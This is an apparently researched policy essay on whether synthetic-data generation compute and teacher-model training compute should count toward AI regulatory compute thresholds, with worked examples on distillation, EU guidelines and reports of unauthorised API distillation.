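Reinforcement learning combines generation and updates, so R1-Zero does not isolate the contribution of generation. Experiments that change the data but hold the student's training fixed are more informative.

The OpenThoughts team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments while designing its public collection of reasoning examples. For each choice, it fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on about 31,600 examples. QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 when used as the teacher, even though R1 scores higher on some of the same reasoning tests and takes slightly more compute to write a token (it uses 37 billion active parameters, compared with 32 billion for QwQ). None of the methods the team tried for filtering out bad answers significantly improved on keeping everything.

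The filtering result is a problem for the European Commission's rule on discarded samples. A developer who generated three answers for each one it kept, using a filter that made no difference, would triple its generation compute without getting a more capable student. But the result probably doesn't extend to every kind of selection. A student can still learn a lot of sound reasoning from a strong teacher's wrong answer, but much less from a program that doesn't compile. When a model trains on its own attempts, most of what it learns comes from the check on each attempt.

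Pre-training experiments also show large gains from synthetic data, but those gains have no steady relation to the compute used to generate it. *BeyondWeb*, a study of rephrased web text, reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on ordinary web data and 2.7 times faster than on an earlier synthetic dataset from NVIDIA. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of the new data beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an older dataset mostly written from scratch by a larger model. Returns diminish once the rephrasing model exceeds about 3 billion parameters, so using one ten times that size would multiply the generation compute by ten and might add very little. DatologyAI, which ran these comparisons, sells data curation and so has an interest in showing large gains.

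In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of better data and better model designs. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The datasets improved through wider collection, cleaner extraction and better filtering, much of which takes little compute. The experiment is good evidence that data quality matters to capability, but it provides no evidence that generation compute measures data quality. Its training runs were also very small, at a millionth of the EU threshold.

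### When the larger total is closer

These results suggest a rough test for whether to count generation. Suppose that synthetic data makes a student's training g times as efficient, so that with U operations of updates it does as well as a model with g × U operations on ordinary data. Let r be the ratio of generation to updates. A total that leaves out generation is then too low by a factor of g. A total that includes it is (1 + r) × U, which is too high by a factor of (1 + r) ÷ g if r is large. The two errors are equal when g² = 1 + r, so:

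Counting generation gives the closer total if g is greater than √(1 + r)

| Case | Generation ÷ updates (r) | Efficiency gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, with a teacher of 100 billion active parameters | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| phi-4 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Worked example, one sample in ten kept | 3 | 2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 540 | 23 |

For phi-4, the synthetic data only had to make training 12 per cent more efficient, which is plausible because Microsoft built the model around such data. AlphaGo Zero probably passes too, because it had no other data to learn from. The worked example is doubtful because its synthetic text is only 13 per cent of the training tokens but would have to double the efficiency of the whole run. *BeyondWeb* shows that a doubling is possible, but for datasets with a much larger synthetic share.

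So counting generation is easiest to justify for language models whose totals it hardly changes. It is harder to justify for a student model whose developer selected heavily from a large teacher's output, where it is also most likely to decide whether the model crosses the threshold. The test treats overcounting and undercounting as equally bad, but under a reporting threshold, missing a dangerous model is worse than requiring a report on a harmless one. A regulator who accepts that should count generation at somewhat lower gains than the table gives.

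### Claude models below 10^26

Figures Anthropic released in December 2026 make the choice of counting rule look like a fairly small part of the problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December that people overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its Claude models. Most of the models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish explained that many recent gains came from better algorithms, not just more compute.

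In a post published the same day, Kaplan gives the same figure and adds that many of the models used "considerably less". According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic clarified on X that the figure covers post-training and reinforcement learning, which would naturally include the rollouts. It is unclear whether the figure also includes compute used to generate text with separate teacher models. Kaplan's reported remarks are only weak evidence that it excludes synthetic data. He reportedly called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it, and contrasted this with the total for a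 single run. That contrast could mean that synthetic data is outside the figure, but he also listed reinforcement learning, which the figure reportedly includes.

If the figure excludes the compute used to generate teachers' text, some of these models would have higher totals under the European Commission's rule. A Claude model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 if generation added a quarter to its total, as it would at phi-4's ratio. One at 3 × 10^25 would reach 10^26 only if private generation used 2.3 times as much compute as everything already in its total, which seems unlikely.

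The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. If that's right, the American thresholds still cover the strongest Claude models but not the tier below, and Anthropic would remain a "frontier developer" under California's SB 53.

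No counting rule can correct for better algorithms. If the two gains that Patel and Han measured multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or almost twice as efficient each year. At that rate, training becomes four times as efficient in a little over two years, the same factor by which generation increases the total in the worked example. Even a regulator that counted every rollout and rejected sample perfectly would have to move the threshold as algorithms improved.

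### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold. The company supported SB 53 and its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which McCandlish describes as a starting point. Its June 2026 policy framework, written mainly for the US federal government, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP (Anthropic, 2026). Developers above it would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, and bring in independent evaluators, but only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

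According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might newly cover more models from Anthropic than from most other companies. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although outsiders can't check this efficiency claim because companies keep their training compute secret.

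David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November. He argued that it is about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Rules meant for the most advanced systems would then apply to developers of much weaker ones, and established companies could absorb the cost more easily than smaller rivals. Fortune (2026) had already reported in August that Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture", meaning that he was using fears about AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

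The objection is strong against a 10^25 FLOP threshold with no other test. At the chip rental price assumed earlier for New York's distillation clause, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's actual proposal, because few start-ups would meet its revenue or spending test. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies the proposal would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's remarks doesn't mention the test. Congress could adopt the lower threshold without the test, and small developers would then have good reason to complain.

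Sacks's figure of 10^27 also looks too high for frontier models in general. Most of Anthropic's models for the year were at less than a tenth of it, according to McCandlish's statement four days later, though the largest models from Anthropic and its competitors could be closer.

Erben and colleagues went in the opposite direction, advising the European Commission to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. On Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would then have fallen below it, unless the compute used to generate private synthetic data put them back above. The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic's second condition excludes all but the largest developers. The EU's presumption has no test of company size, so a threshold of 10^25 covers every developer whose model exceeds it.

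Anthropic's scope provisions don't specify which operations count as "training FLOP". The omission matters more at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^26, because distilled and mid-sized models are closer to the lower threshold.

### Counting more, lowering the line, or judging something else

Counting generation compute would cover different models than lowering the threshold would. The table applies each change to American law, assuming that the current threshold of 10^26 operations applies only to compute used for training updates.

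| Model | Count generation, keep 10^26 | Count updates only, lower to 10^25 | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP of updates, with generation at phi-4's ratio | Below | Above | Above |
| Worked example: 2.7 × 10^24 of updates, 8 × 10^24 of generation | Below | Below | Above |
| R1-Zero: about 4 × 10^24 in all | Below | Below | Below |

For large models like those Anthropic described, lowering the threshold accounts for nearly all of the difference in coverage. Counting generation changes the result only for the distilled student, and only if the threshold is also lowered. Neither change would have put R1-Zero over the threshold, though its reasoning abilities were among the best of any open model when DeepSeek released it in January 2025.

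Judging models by capability would catch a model like that and remove the question of synthetic data, because a model gets the same test score however its developer produced the training text. Kaplan argues, according to 机器之心, that developers would also find a capability score harder to manipulate than pre-training loss. A developer can make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a capability score, it has to make its product worse or lie about the results. In its framework, Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may become sensible as dangerous models take less compute to train.

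But a regulator can't test a model before it exists, and testing is getting more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. One reason is that results depend on how much compute the tester allows. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving when they get more compute per task than they ever used in training. A test that allows a normal amount of compute can miss what such a model does with much more. Tools cause a similar problem, since a model that can run code and search the web may pass a test that it fails without them.

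Capability rules can also be vague. Fortune (2026) reported in August on an American framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before release. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either term. Developers can't tell whether a model meets an undefined standard, whereas they can work out, at least roughly, whether its training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP.

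Rules can instead apply to companies, as Anthropic's revenue and spending tests partly do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go much further by proposing that each AI company log all its computing in chip-hours, label every job by purpose, and publish the shares. In one of their examples, capabilities research falls from 66 per cent of a company's compute before a slowdown to 20 per cent during it. This log would record generation once, and nobody would have to decide which model it belonged to or whether a failed batch counted.

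However, Dean and Larsen designed their company test to verify that companies are slowing down, and it wouldn't show which model needs testing. A company test also misses a small developer who fine-tunes a capable model on the outputs of a large company's model. The regulator would have to find the small developer's model by its capabilities, or by a total that includes the teacher model's compute.

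## Should the compute that trained the teacher count as well?

Counting generation includes the compute for running the teacher but not for training it, which is usually much larger. Suppose the teacher in the worked example, with 200 billion active parameters, was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is thirty times the 8 × 10^23 FLOP it took to generate the student's 2 trillion synthetic tokens, assuming the developer discarded none.

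Both costs scale with the teacher's size, so their ratio depends only on tokens:

Teacher's training ÷ generation ≈ 3 × tokens the teacher trained on ÷ tokens it processed for the student

Generating the data takes more compute than training the teacher only if the teacher processes more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which here means more than 60 trillion. Even if the developer keeps only one sample in ten, the teacher generates 20 trillion tokens, which takes a third of the compute used to train it.

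The gap is far wider in fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and notes that about 4 billion tokens of its output are enough to distil it. Generating those tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. A rule that counts only generation therefore misses most of the compute behind the student's data. The case for counting the rest depends on how much of the teacher's training benefits the student.

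### How much the teacher's training is worth

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues measured this directly in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study from Apple. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, on text the teacher had not seen. The researchers then measured each student's loss (lower is better) on held-out text.

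In one set of runs, the researchers used each of six teachers to train students of many sizes, trading student size against student tokens within fixed compute budgets. In another, they fixed the students and traded the teacher's size against its training data. They needed both sets because a large teacher trained on little data can take as much compute to train as a small teacher trained on a lot.

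Only the teacher's loss turned out to matter. A large teacher and a small one with the same loss produced equally good students. The researchers fitted a formula to all the runs that predicts a student's loss to within about 1 per cent. In simplified form, it is:

Student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation gap

The imitation gap shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. It grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy.

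Generation compute is an imperfect measure of what a student received from its teacher, because it depends on the teacher's size but not on how long the teacher trained. A 200-billion-parameter teacher trained on 1 trillion tokens uses the same compute to generate each token as one trained on 20 trillion, although the first would almost certainly teach the student much less.

To compare distillation with ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues added up the compute for training the student, producing the teacher's outputs and training the teacher. They then used their formula to find the split that gives the best student for a given total:

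| Student's parameters | Total compute (FLOP) | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion | Up to about 10^21 | Mostly teacher training |
| Up to about 3 billion | About 10^25 or more | Half student training, half teacher outputs, with much less for teacher training |
| About 10 billion or more | Up to about 10^21 | Mostly student training |
| About 10 billion or more | About 10^25 or more | A third each |

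The rows for 10^25 FLOP are extrapolations, since training even the study's largest model on its largest number of tokens would have taken only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. But they suggest that the worked example devotes far too much of its compute to training the teacher, which takes 87 per cent of the total. A developer would train such a large teacher only if it had other uses for the model, such as selling access or teaching many students.

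Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on those other uses. If the teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, up to a budget that grows with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does just as well, because the student's size limits both methods. If the developer must also train the teacher, and has only one student to teach, ordinary training does at least as well at every budget, since training a second model first should not beat training the student directly on the text it is supposed to predict. With several students, the developer trains the teacher only once, and distillation can again be the better method.

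These results put bounds on a sensible total. Where distillation helps, the student is better than the compute for its own updates would suggest. But a developer who used all three amounts of compute for ordinary training would get a student of the same size that was at least as good. Counting all of the teacher's training toward one student therefore overstates how much ordinary training it would take to match that student. The upper bound may not hold for reasoning, which students pick up quickly from written traces and which these experiments didn't measure. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to apply to training on a teacher's text, but they tested only training on its probabilities.

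### Better teachers and worse students

The students that learned from DeepSeek-R1 show how much a strong teacher can pass on. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output, and Epoch AI lists their scores on three tests:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
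| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

According to Epoch AI, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude. Across a broader range of abilities, it tentatively guesses that the reduction is severalfold, probably less than tenfold. Distilled models can be weak outside the areas their developers focused on. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts. Still, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

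If "several-fold" means three to five times, the student in the worked example is equivalent to a model trained in the ordinary way with between 8 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's total is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the teacher's training and 2.75 × 10^25 with it, and neither total is very close to that range.

A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helps only up to a point, after which the gap between student and teacher grows faster than the teacher's loss falls. They reproduced this with very small networks on a puzzle with easy and hard cases, where a student of fixed width improved and then got worse as the teacher got wider. Giving one teacher more training data had a similar effect, so the teacher's size alone doesn't explain it. Their explanation is that a very capable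 teacher uses part of its capacity for patterns the student can't represent, at the expense of patterns the student could have learned. They prove this for a simple mathematical model.

If the teacher's training compute counted, training the teacher past that point would raise the student's total while making the student less capable. This is probably a minor problem near a legal threshold, because larger students can make use of stronger teachers. But a regulator still can't assume that doubling the teacher's training compute makes the student better, let alone twice as good.

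### One teacher, ten students

Suppose the teacher writes a separate 2 trillion tokens for each of ten students like the one in the worked example, and the developer keeps them all. Each student has 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of updates and generation. Together with the teacher's training, the whole project takes 5.9 × 10^25. A regulator could charge for the teacher's training in four ways:

| Rule for the teacher's training | Charge per student (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
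|---|---|---|---|
| In full to every student | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.75 × 10^25 | All ten |
| Divided equally | 2.4 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 | None |
| Only the extra cost, for a teacher trained just for these students | 2.4 × 10^25 for the first, then nothing | 2.75 × 10^25, then 3.5 × 10^24 | The first |
| Nothing | 0 | 3.5 × 10^24 | None |

If all of the teacher's training compute counts, students of very different sizes get similar totals. A student with 3 billion parameters instead of 30 billion, trained on the same tokens, would total 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 9 per cent less, although it would be far less capable.

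Dividing the teacher's training compute equally among its students makes the totals add up to the compute that the developer used, but each student's total then depends on how many others there are. With three students, each total is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, and with four it is 9.5 × 10^24, so the developer could bring the first three below the threshold just by training a fourth. Dividing it in proportion to the tokens each receives would instead let commercial use reduce the students' shares. If the teacher also generated 180 trillion tokens for customers, each student's share would be 1 per cent, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

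Counting only the extra compute means counting only the teacher training that the developer would not have done without the student. A developer would reason the same way when deciding whether distillation is worth it, but the result depends on the order in which the students are trained and on why the teacher was trained. With ten students, all of the teacher's compute counts toward the first and none toward the other nine, even if all ten are equally capable. If the developer would have trained the teacher anyway, none of it counts toward any student. The developer's purpose can be hard to establish. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company later discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. A regulator would have to decide whether Meta trained Behemoth mainly to release it or mainly to teach the smaller models.

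The simplest rule is to count none of the teacher's training compute, and the European Commission's guidelines follow it by excluding parent models. But counting generation while leaving out the teacher's training gives developers an incentive to use small teachers with very long training. When Busbridge and colleagues left the teacher's training out of the compute total, the optimal amount of teacher training data was the most they allowed, 10^17 tokens. In the worked example, a teacher with 100 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take the same 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train as the original. If one sample in ten were kept, using this teacher would reduce the student's total from 1.07 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Developers already have a commercial reason to prefer such teachers, because they cost less to run.

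### Arguments for leaving it out

Double counting is the most obvious objection to counting the teacher's training compute in full for each student, but a threshold applies to each model separately, so the totals don't need to sum to the compute actually used. In the ten-student case, they sum to 2.75 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the actual amount. The European Commission already accepts double counting for reused parameters. If ten developers fine-tune the same open model, each includes its training compute in full.

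A better objection is that nobody can work out how much a teacher's training contributes to a student's gain. Erben and colleagues argue that even a developer with complete information about every model that helped make its data could not determine how much those models' training improved the data, or convert a measured improvement into a number of operations. The Apple formula partly answers this objection, because it predicts a student's loss from the teacher's. But it covers only one kind of distillation on one dataset, and a law would need a formula that worked for every method.

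Most developers don't have complete information either. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that used 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute. Counting the teachers' training compute requires knowing how much data each model was trained on as well as its size, and companies guard the amount of data at least as closely.

The teacher may also have been trained on another model's outputs. If each model's total includes its teacher's full total, the totals grow with each generation, and a small model at the end of a long line could have a total larger than the compute used to train any single model. A regulator could count only the compute used to train the immediate teacher, but developers could then keep a large teacher out of the count by putting an intermediate model between it and the final student.

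Weighting each teacher by its share of the student's training tokens would keep the sum finite. In the worked example that share is 13 per cent, so 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of the teacher's training compute would count toward the student's total. If the teacher had its own teacher, which supplied the same share of its data, that model would add only about 2 per cent of its training compute. But token share is a poor measure of influence. The 4 billion tokens that are enough to distil R1 would be 0.04 per cent of the data for a student pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens.

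Another way to end the chain is to take the largest total in a model's ancestry instead of the sum. Erben and colleagues recommend this for models built from several existing models' parameters, reasoning that combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. They don't extend it to distillation, where it would make the student's total 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP no matter how many generations came before. It would also give the smallest of R1's students the same total as the teacher, although that student answered 28.9 per cent of the AIME questions correctly and the teacher 79.8 per cent.

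### Arguments for counting it

The student benefits from the teacher's training even if a regulator cannot measure the benefit. Epoch AI argues that the compute used to train the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. It cites the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. A regulator who counted only the student's training compute would expect a much weaker model.

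It is also hard to justify counting the compute used to train a parent model when a developer copies its parameters but not when the developer copies its behaviour. DistilBERT's developers did both, since they started the student from every second layer of BERT and then distilled BERT into it. The European Commission's guidelines conflict on a modern model made this way. They include the parent's training compute because the student reused the parent's parameters, but exclude it because the parent was also the teacher in distillation.

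The exclusion is hardest to justify when the developer trains the teachers from the student, as NVIDIA did with several of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers. Suppose a developer has spent 7 × 10^24 FLOP on a model and plans another 4 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. If it trains the model directly, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If it instead trains ten copies as specialists and distils them back into the original, the guidelines seem to exclude the specialists' training, and the total stays well under 10^25.

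The practical objections don't apply to such specialists, because the developer trained them itself, knows how much compute that took, and did it to improve this one model. Erben and colleagues already count the training of both models when two models improve each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one model makes fake images and the other learns to spot them. Counting teachers that a developer derives from the student and trains to improve it would be a modest extension of that approach.

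If a company keeps a powerful teacher for internal use and sells only its students, the compute used to train the teacher may not appear in any total that the regulator sees. Leaving that compute out of the students' totals does less harm when the teacher is also on the market, because the regulator can then examine the teacher directly.

### A rule based on ancestry

A law could instead cover a student because of which model taught it, without counting the teacher's compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act did this for some distilled models, until the legislature removed the provision. The advantage is that a developer would only need to know which model taught the student. If the regulator published a list of covered teachers, nobody would need to know their size or training data.

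The law would first have to define what makes a model a teacher. A model that writes solutions or supplies probabilities for a student to train on clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether rewriting web pages, grading another model's answers or inventing questions should count, though each can pass on some of the teacher's judgement. The law would also have to say whether a student's own students are covered. Covering them could bring in most new models within a few years. Otherwise, the original teacher's compute would not count for any model trained through an intermediate one.

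The rule would also need a minimum amount of teacher output, because ordinary web text now contains a lot of AI output that developers never asked for. It would be better to set this minimum as a fixed number of tokens, counting only text that the developer knowingly collected from a covered model. A minimum share of the training data wouldn't work, as the R1 example shows.

The teacher's legal duties shouldn't apply to every student, so the law needs a test of how similar a student is to its teacher. Suppose a student counts as similar if it reaches 90 per cent of the teacher's score on a benchmark. R1's 32-billion-parameter student would pass on AIME and MATH but not on GPQA, and its 7-billion-parameter student would pass only on MATH, so the choice of benchmark would matter as much as the percentage.

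A minimum amount of compute would protect small developers, but it is difficult to set. It could follow the EU's rule on modified models. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For distillation, the same rule would be looser for students of stronger teachers, when it should be stricter. The student in the worked example could use up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP before the law covered it, while a student of R1 could use only 1.3 × 10^24.

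A fixed minimum low enough to include an inexpensive student would also include many hobbyists and university projects. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens, for example, takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs less than $1,000 at the chip price assumed earlier. An ancestry rule would therefore be more useful for choosing which models to test than for imposing full duties automatically. The EU offers a precedent for lighter duties, since a company that modifies a model there has to document only its changes and the new training data.

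## Who is charged for bought, shared or published data, and can the count be checked?

The student in the worked example trained on 2 trillion synthetic tokens, which its developer could have obtained in several ways. A rule that counts only updates gives the same total in every case, because the student performs the same operations on a token wherever it came from. A rule that counts everything should also give one total, because some teacher had to write the text, but the developer may not have the figures to calculate it. The table assumes, as before, a teacher with 200 billion active parameters and a developer who keeps one sample in ten.

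| Source of the synthetic tokens | Count everything (FLOP) | Count updates only (FLOP) | What the developer may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own teacher | 1.07 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | Nothing, if it kept its logs |
| Another company's API | 1.07 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | The teacher's size |
| A vendor that used several models | 1.07 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | Each model's size and share of the work, and the rejection rate |
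| A published dataset | 1.07 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | The rejection rate, and sometimes the teacher |
| Conversations with customers | 2.7 × 10^24 to 1.07 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | Which conversations count |

### Text from another company's models

In-house data causes few problems because the developer knows the teacher's size, and the serving logs record how many tokens the teacher processed, including those in rejected samples.

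An API is a service that runs a model remotely and usually bills customers by the token. A developer who buys text this way knows roughly how many tokens it paid for, but not the size of the model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, Claude returns a reference to its raw reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, so a buyer who counted only the text it had saved would miss the reasoning tokens.

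The buyer may not know which model wrote the text. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as the work of its own Kimi models. If this is true, anyone who trained on those answers would have calculated the compute used to generate them from the wrong model's size.

Some purchased output never becomes training text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and says that other buyers collect tasks for a model to practise on. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu ran captured reasoning traces through Claude a second time to clean them up. A full count would include the grading, the task writing and both passes over the reasoning.

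The calculation is even harder when a vendor combines several models. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers from 17 models. The preference data for Tülu 405B came from a pipeline modelled on it, in which the developers paired better answers with worse ones and left some answers out. To calculate the compute behind one pair, a developer would need to know the size of each model that answered, the length of every answer (including the unused ones) and the size of the model that graded them.

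Without the missing figures, the developer can't calculate exactly how much compute went into generating a collection of this kind, but it can show that the amount is negligible. Suppose the collection has 250,000 answers of 500 tokens each. Even if every model that wrote them had a trillion active parameters, generating the answers would take only 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, one 40,000th of the EU threshold.

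The problem becomes serious when a vendor uses closed models to write trillions of tokens. The vendor can tell the buyer how many tokens each model processed, but only the models' owners can convert those counts into FLOP. A regulator could publish a default number of operations per token for each closed model. If the defaults were high, buyers would have a reason to ask the owner for the true figure, which the owner could give the regulator in confidence. The European Commission's guidelines contain no such defaults.

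If a vendor sells the same dataset to ten developers, the guidelines seem to require each of them to count all of the generation compute. If the buyers divided it instead, a model's total would fall whenever the vendor sold another copy, even after the model's release. Dividing the compute used to train the teacher would cause the same problem.

### The exemption for published data

The EU's rule excludes the 8 × 10^24 FLOP of generation in the worked example from the total if the dataset is public. The European Commission's reason is that synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for text that a developer crawls from the web, because much AI-written text online has no label, and a developer can't look up the size of a model it can't identify.

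The reason is weaker for datasets with good documentation. OpenResearcher, for example, discloses that its web-research rollouts came from gpt-oss-120b, whose size is public. The reason doesn't apply when the developer generated and published the data itself. In the worked example, uploading the dataset reduces the student's total from 1.07 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, although the student and its training data stay the same.

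The annex to the guidelines doesn't define "publicly accessible", so it's unclear whether a dataset qualifies if users must register or accept a restrictive licence. It also doesn't specify whether the developer must publish the data before training, before releasing the model, or at any time.

The exemption also leaves unclear whether compute used to generate rejected samples counts. Suppose the developer keeps a tenth of its samples, publishes those and deletes the rest. If the exemption covers all the compute used to find the published samples, none of the generation compute counts. If it covers only the compute that generated the published samples themselves, 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP still counts and the student's total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

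Publishing a dataset just to escape the count would be expensive. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the data in the worked example cost at least $9 million to generate, and competitors could then use it for free. The exemption also benefits the public, because researchers and regulators can inspect the published data and other developers don't have to generate it again.

The Commission could keep the exemption for public data but withdraw it for data that a developer generated, or paid someone to generate, for its own model. That would better fit the stated reason for the exemption, since a developer can distinguish its own data from the rest of the web. It would also remove one incentive to publish such data.

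### One forward pass, two purposes

Some companies train on conversations between their models and their customers. The model's side of a conversation is private synthetic data, but the company ran the model to answer a customer and may have decided only later to train on the answer.

Suppose the teacher in the worked example is a commercial model, and the developer selects 2 trillion tokens from 20 trillion that the model processed for customers. There are three ways to count them:

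- If customer service never counts as training, the student's total is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.
- If only the selected conversations count, it is 3.5 × 10^24.
- If the other conversations count as discarded samples, it is 1.07 × 10^25.

Recital 111 supports the lowest total because it refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and the company intended to serve customers. The European Commission's rule on private synthetic data supports a higher total because it doesn't depend on why the company generated the data.

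Counting only the selected conversations seems most reasonable. The Commission includes rejected samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, but here the company would have processed the other 18 trillion tokens anyway. Counting them would also make a new model's total depend on how popular the previous model was. DeepSeek's public service needed fresh computation for 434 billion tokens on one day in 2025. At that rate, a year of service from a model with 37 billion active parameters takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold. A free service that a company runs mainly to collect training data would be harder to classify.

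Several companies can be involved in the same conversation. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot gave its customers answers from Claude, saved some of those answers and trained its own model on them. If so, the same forward passes both served a customer and produced training data. Resellers of access to Claude also saved their customers' conversations, often without the customers' knowledge, and sold them to AI developers. If the threshold included this compute, a developer who bought such a conversation would have to count forward passes that a stranger had requested for an unrelated purpose.

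### How much compute does API distillation take?

Ten million exchanges of 5,000 tokens come to 50 billion tokens. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, processing them takes 2 × 100 billion × 50 billion, or 10^22 FLOP, which is a thousandth of the EU threshold.

In 2026, Anthropic published several counts of exchanges that it believes Chinese companies used for unauthorised distillation. In February, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together, including 13 million to MiniMax. The figures in its September report are much larger. The table converts both sets into FLOP and assumes the same teacher size, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed Claude's. It includes a higher estimate because exchanges with agents can be far longer than 5,000 tokens.

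| Companies and period | Exchanges | At 5,000 tokens each (FLOP) | At 50,000 tokens each (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

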